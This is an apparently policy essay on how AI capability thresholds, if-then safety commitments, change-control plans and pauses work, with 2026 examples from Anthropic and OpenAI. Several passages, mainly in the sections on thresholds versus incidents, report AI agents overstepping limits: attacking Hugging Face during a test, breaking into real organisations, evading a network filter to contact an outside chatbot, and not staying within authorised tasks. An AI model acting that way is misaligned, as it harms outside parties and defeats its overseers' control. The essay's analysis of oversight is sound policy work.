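A developer can work out how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. A model also can't lower its compute figure by recognising a test and doing badly. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using compute as a first filter to identify which models regulators should look at more closely, and they don't treat it as a measure of danger.

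The filter gets worse as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model as good as one trained with 10²⁵ operations would need about 1.25 × 10²⁴ two years later and 1.6 × 10²³ after four years. The estimate is rough, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Over four years, the compute needed could fall anywhere from 11-fold to nearly 800-fold, but even the smallest reduction would put the later model under the limit.

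Inference compute also weakens the filter, because the 10²⁵ limit counts only computation done before release. In UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, giving models more tokens lengthened their time horizons, but those extra tokens would not count towards the limit.

Whether the EU should lower or raise the limit depends on its purpose. Regulators would have to keep lowering it to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability. But the Act defines the relevant abilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and by that standard the limit soon becomes too low. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by June 2025, many of them no longer near the frontier.

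Because the figure was expected to need changes, the Act lets the European Commission amend it, or supplement it with benchmarks, through a delegated act, which is much quicker than passing a new law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists, and a developer above the limit can argue that its model poses no such risk. These provisions make the number less important, but they still depend on someone noticing that a model is unusual.

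### Promises to act if an ability appears

Karnofsky described an alternative in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay release or further development if the safeguards aren't ready. In one of his examples, the ability is talking a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, and the developer must ensure that customers can't easily get that help.

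People who disagree about when an ability will appear, or whether it ever will, can support the same promise, because it requires little of anyone until then. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds of this kind. Karnofsky saw voluntary promises partly as a way to find out what works before governments adopt anything similar.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It was modeled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs, so a more capable model needs stricter protection. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each kind of danger. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI said it would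 halt development of a Critical model until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied their thresholds. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protection against theft and against misuse for weapons, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology two months later. Neither company had shown that its model could really help a novice make a weapon, but both acted because they couldn't rule it out. That is reasonable, since the tests can't prove that an ability is absent.

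An if-then commitment covers only dangers that someone has thought of. It also gives a developer a reason to interpret a borderline result in its own favour, since crossing a threshold means more expense or a delay.

### Rules about change

Medical regulators can approve a product's future versions in advance. In the past, a company that sold software for spotting strokes on brain scans might have had to apply again each time it significantly retrained the software. A 2022 law lets the company submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application.

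According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance of December 2024, the plan has three parts: a description of the changes the company intends to make, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data the company will use, how it will retrain and test the software, and what results a new version must achieve. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the company can release any version that satisfies it without applying again. A version that fails the agreed tests must stay off the market or go through the usual review.

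This kind of plan deals with the risk that an old record may not apply to a new version, because the company and the regulator agree in advance on how to check. But it works only while the software keeps the same intended use. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list the changes it expects, and customers will use the new version for things the old one couldn't do. A hospital or bank could still use such a plan for one product built on the model and agree on the tests that any replacement model has to pass.

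California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish their own safety framework, follow it, review it at least once a year, and explain any significant change within 30 days. Companies still set most of the thresholds themselves, but they can no longer change them without disclosing it. A state agency must also recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the legal definition of a frontier model, though only the legislature can make that change.

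A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, puts more pressure on them to reconsider the law but doesn't guarantee that they will. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire after four years, then made 14 of them permanent. By contrast, a US law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber attacks lapsed for six weeks in late 2025, mainly because Congress was deadlocked over other things. A sunset clause therefore suits a rule that could lapse for a while without much harm. For a rule that guards against a catastrophe, a scheduled review is safer because the rule stays in force until someone changes it.

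### How much warning is enough?

Whoever sets the threshold, safeguards have to be ready before a model becomes dangerous, so the alarm must go off at some lower level. The gap between the two levels is the safety margin. In the worst case, a model passes the alarm level just after a test. Nobody notices until the next test, and the developer then needs time to install the safeguards. The margin M must therefore cover the growth over both periods:

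M = g × (T + S)

Here g is the growth in capability per year, T is the number of years between tests, and S is the number of years needed to install safeguards.

Suppose a developer tests every six months and needs three months to install safeguards. The leading score on Epoch's index has been rising by about 15 points a year. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and at that pace the score would rise by 28.5 points a year. This figure is only illustrative, because METR measured the speedup on Anthropic's own index rather than Epoch's.

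| | 15 points a year | 28.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between tests (6 months) | 7.5 points | 14.3 points |
| Growth while installing safeguards (3 months) | 3.8 points | 7.1 points |
| Margin needed | 11.3 points | 21.4 points |
| Time that an 11.3-point margin lasts | 9 months | 4.7 months |

Eleven points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. At the faster rate, a margin of that size would run out before the next test. METR's confidence interval for the acceleration is 1.5 to 2.8, which means the margin would last about three to six months.

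Testing after a fixed amount of progress is better than testing on fixed dates. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, called for new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which also counts improvements in efficiency. If a developer tests after every 4 points of progress and still needs three months for safeguards, the margin it needs at the faster rate is 4 + 7.1 = 11.1 points, so the original margin is just enough. The developer would then test about every seven weeks.

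Working on safeguards before the alarm goes off also helps. If they are already finished, S is zero, and a six-month test interval needs 14.3 points at the faster rate instead of 21.4. The drawback is that some of the work will protect against abilities that never appear.

The real margin would have to be larger, because tests often understate what a model can do. Nobody knows the index score at which a particular danger begins. OpenAI's cybersecurity levels are a more direct guide to the time available. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and named its first Critical model on 1 September. The gap was about seven months, less than the nine that the developer in the example would need.

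### What happened to the promises in 2026?

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published plans and risk reports, and it requires less of Anthropic in the situation that matters most, when rivals are close behind and safeguards aren't ready.

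METR reviewed one of these risk reports in May. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Much of the argument depended on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

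It eventually agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field of research. The lack of public reports counted as evidence only because the model had been in use for months. A reviewer deciding before release would not have had that evidence.

METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. By November, this was the main dispute.

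Anthropic's July 2026 policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly be due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors before its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's study of the company that Anthropic had already met it.

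The data can't settle this, because METR's interval for the speed-up includes values both above and below two. The policy's wording favours Cotra on some points, since Anthropic only has to expect a doubling and AI only has to be a plausible cause. But the policy also refers to the *fastest* sustained rate in the past, and a higher starting rate would make the acceleration smaller. Sam McCandlish, who oversees the policy, said in the statement reprinted by ETV Bharat that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood in relation to the policy.

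OpenAI's Critical designation is a better example of a threshold that worked as intended. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that on 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls. OpenAI confirmed the designation 25 days later and began releasing Astra two days after that. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

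The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did. It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, since OpenAI both wrote the threshold and decided when it had met the requirements.

### Thresholds or incidents?

OpenAI and Anthropic held back work several times in the second half of 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI later paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

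OpenAI's broadest pause came in September in reaction to an incident, though news accounts differ on which one. Press Trust of India (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that an agent had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connects the pause with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

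| Action in 2026 | What came before it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stops some internal work on Astra, August | It can't rule out the Critical level |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic pauses tests and risky training, August | Break-ins during its own tests |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models, September | Agents escape their limits |
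| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal tests show it doesn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November | No incident, according to Amodei |

Only the first of OpenAI's four actions clearly followed a threshold set in advance. Its pause in reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the company was dealing with the Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability at the same time. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra followed a test of whether the model kept to its instructions, but the published levels are about what a model can do.

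A threshold for hacking ability might have warned of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI did not raise the possibility of a Critical model until some weeks later. The attack also happened during a test, so some safeguards evidently have to be ready before testing begins. The warning-time calculation leaves this out because it assumes that testing is safe and that safeguards can wait for the result.

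Anthropic's November delay fits neither pattern. The company moved the start of its next model's initial training from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that the company acted proactively to hold itself to a higher standard. Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause in February but still delayed a model, so a company can slow down for reasons other than a written commitment, though it can reverse a voluntary decision just as freely.

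### Two proposals for abilities nobody has named

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for a law: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and safety standards that rise with a model's capability. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and the authorities could block training or use if a model was too dangerous.

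The speed limit is the most unusual part. After training a model that is much more capable than the last, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build a better one, and the regulator could extend the wait. This would give researchers time to study the model, and nobody would have to predict which new ability will matter. Anthropic is trying a voluntary version that lasts 14 days and exempts work on safety and security.

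A 90-day wait could noticeably slow the use of new models to improve later ones. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's three latest internal models finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October. If the wait had applied to all three, Anthropic couldn't have used the July model to improve its successors until October, when the others were finished or nearly so. A 14-day wait would have had much less effect. Developers could still use their older models during any wait, so it would only slow the feedback.

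OpenAI has proposed a shared limit on AI progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests basing the limit on log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error that falls as models improve. Developers would agree not to go below a certain value until they had reached a stated milestone in monitoring AI, such as finding a better method than reading a model's written reasoning.

OpenAI wants a limit that doesn't name an ability because it can't predict which abilities will appear next. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test set, and powerful new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. An upgrade to a model at about 0.76 then began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki says none of this was obvious beforehand. He expects more new abilities between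 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

The time available has shrunk on this measure too. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

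A limit on perplexity would account for more efficient training methods, which a compute limit misses, because they lower perplexity even when compute stays the same. A METR staff member quoted by Zvi prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. But like a compute limit, a perplexity limit misses the gains from reasoning before answering. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki admits this, and also that companies' figures are hard to compare because their data differ. A company close to the limit might even be able to avoid crossing it by training on less text of the kind used in the test.

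The proposal also lacks most of what a working rule needs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the proposal doesn't define the milestone or specify who would verify it. OpenAI's leaders developed the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they still didn't say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI relies on agreement between companies, while Amodei wants a law. The two approaches could work together, and Amodei has welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a common scale.

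### Who checks?

Companies have mostly judged for themselves whether they are keeping their promises. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how outsiders would know that Anthropic's November delay had happened, since they had not seen the original date and could not see when training began. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The post adds that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in an October filing. It argues that the delay was real, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

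Legal risk of this kind is one way to address the problem of self-assessment. SB 53 also prohibits developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But an honest company can still judge its own model too favorably, so someone outside the company needs to see the evidence.

METR's May review shows that outsiders can find weaknesses in a company's reasoning, but readers can't fully check its November study because Anthropic redacted parts of it. Zvi Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress use its legal powers to demand the full report. If lawmakers kept the report secret, they could check the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

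Speed is another problem for outside reviewers. METR's study took 11 weeks, longer than a model usually leads Epoch's index. Evaluators who stay inside a company wouldn't have to start over each time, and they could see when a training run began or whether researchers were using a new model too early. Anthropic has begun working with some, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. These evaluators would still need the right to publish what they found, or at least to tell a regulator. Amodei's plan for government-approved auditors could provide that right, though a government would have to find enough qualified people who don't already work for an AI company.

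Better access won't help if the threshold is vague. Even with its unusual access, METR couldn't say for certain whether Anthropic's progress had doubled. A clearer rule would specify the measure, the period for comparison and what to do about a borderline result. For instance, a company could be presumed to have crossed the threshold unless it can show with 95% confidence that the speed-up is less than twofold. METR's estimate would then count as a crossing, and the company would have a reason to collect better data. But a precise rule is easier to satisfy on paper, because a developer can concentrate on the one number that counts.

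Competition is the most serious objection to voluntary promises, and Anthropic's February rewrite is good evidence for it. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position and that a company slowing down alone can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said in June that a global pause would require all the leading companies to take part and a credible way to show they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician the magazine interviewed, doubted that Anthropic really wanted to slow down.

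A law would bind every company in a country equally, which would remove part of the problem, but it might be difficult to pass. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but President Trump and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang opposed it. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects more interest in legislation once the Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist. A US law also wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei wants to deal with them through safety talks and continued limits on chip exports. He opposes a complete halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

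Companies that want to obey the rules complain that if the rules keep changing, they can't tell what they will have to do by the time a product is ready. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order 15 months later. Amodei would let states go further than federal law and would keep companies liable for carelessness even when they had followed the rules. Both ideas could protect the public if the rules fell behind the technology, but they would make a company's obligations harder to predict.

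Regulators can reduce this uncertainty by fixing the procedure for changes, as a predetermined change control plan does for a medical device. A company can then know when the regulator will announce next year's limit and how long it will have to comply, even though it may not know the limit itself. But too much notice would weaken the rule, because models keep improving during the notice period. Six months' notice would add 7.5 points to the safety margin needed if Epoch's index rises by 15 points a year, and about 14 points at the faster rate.
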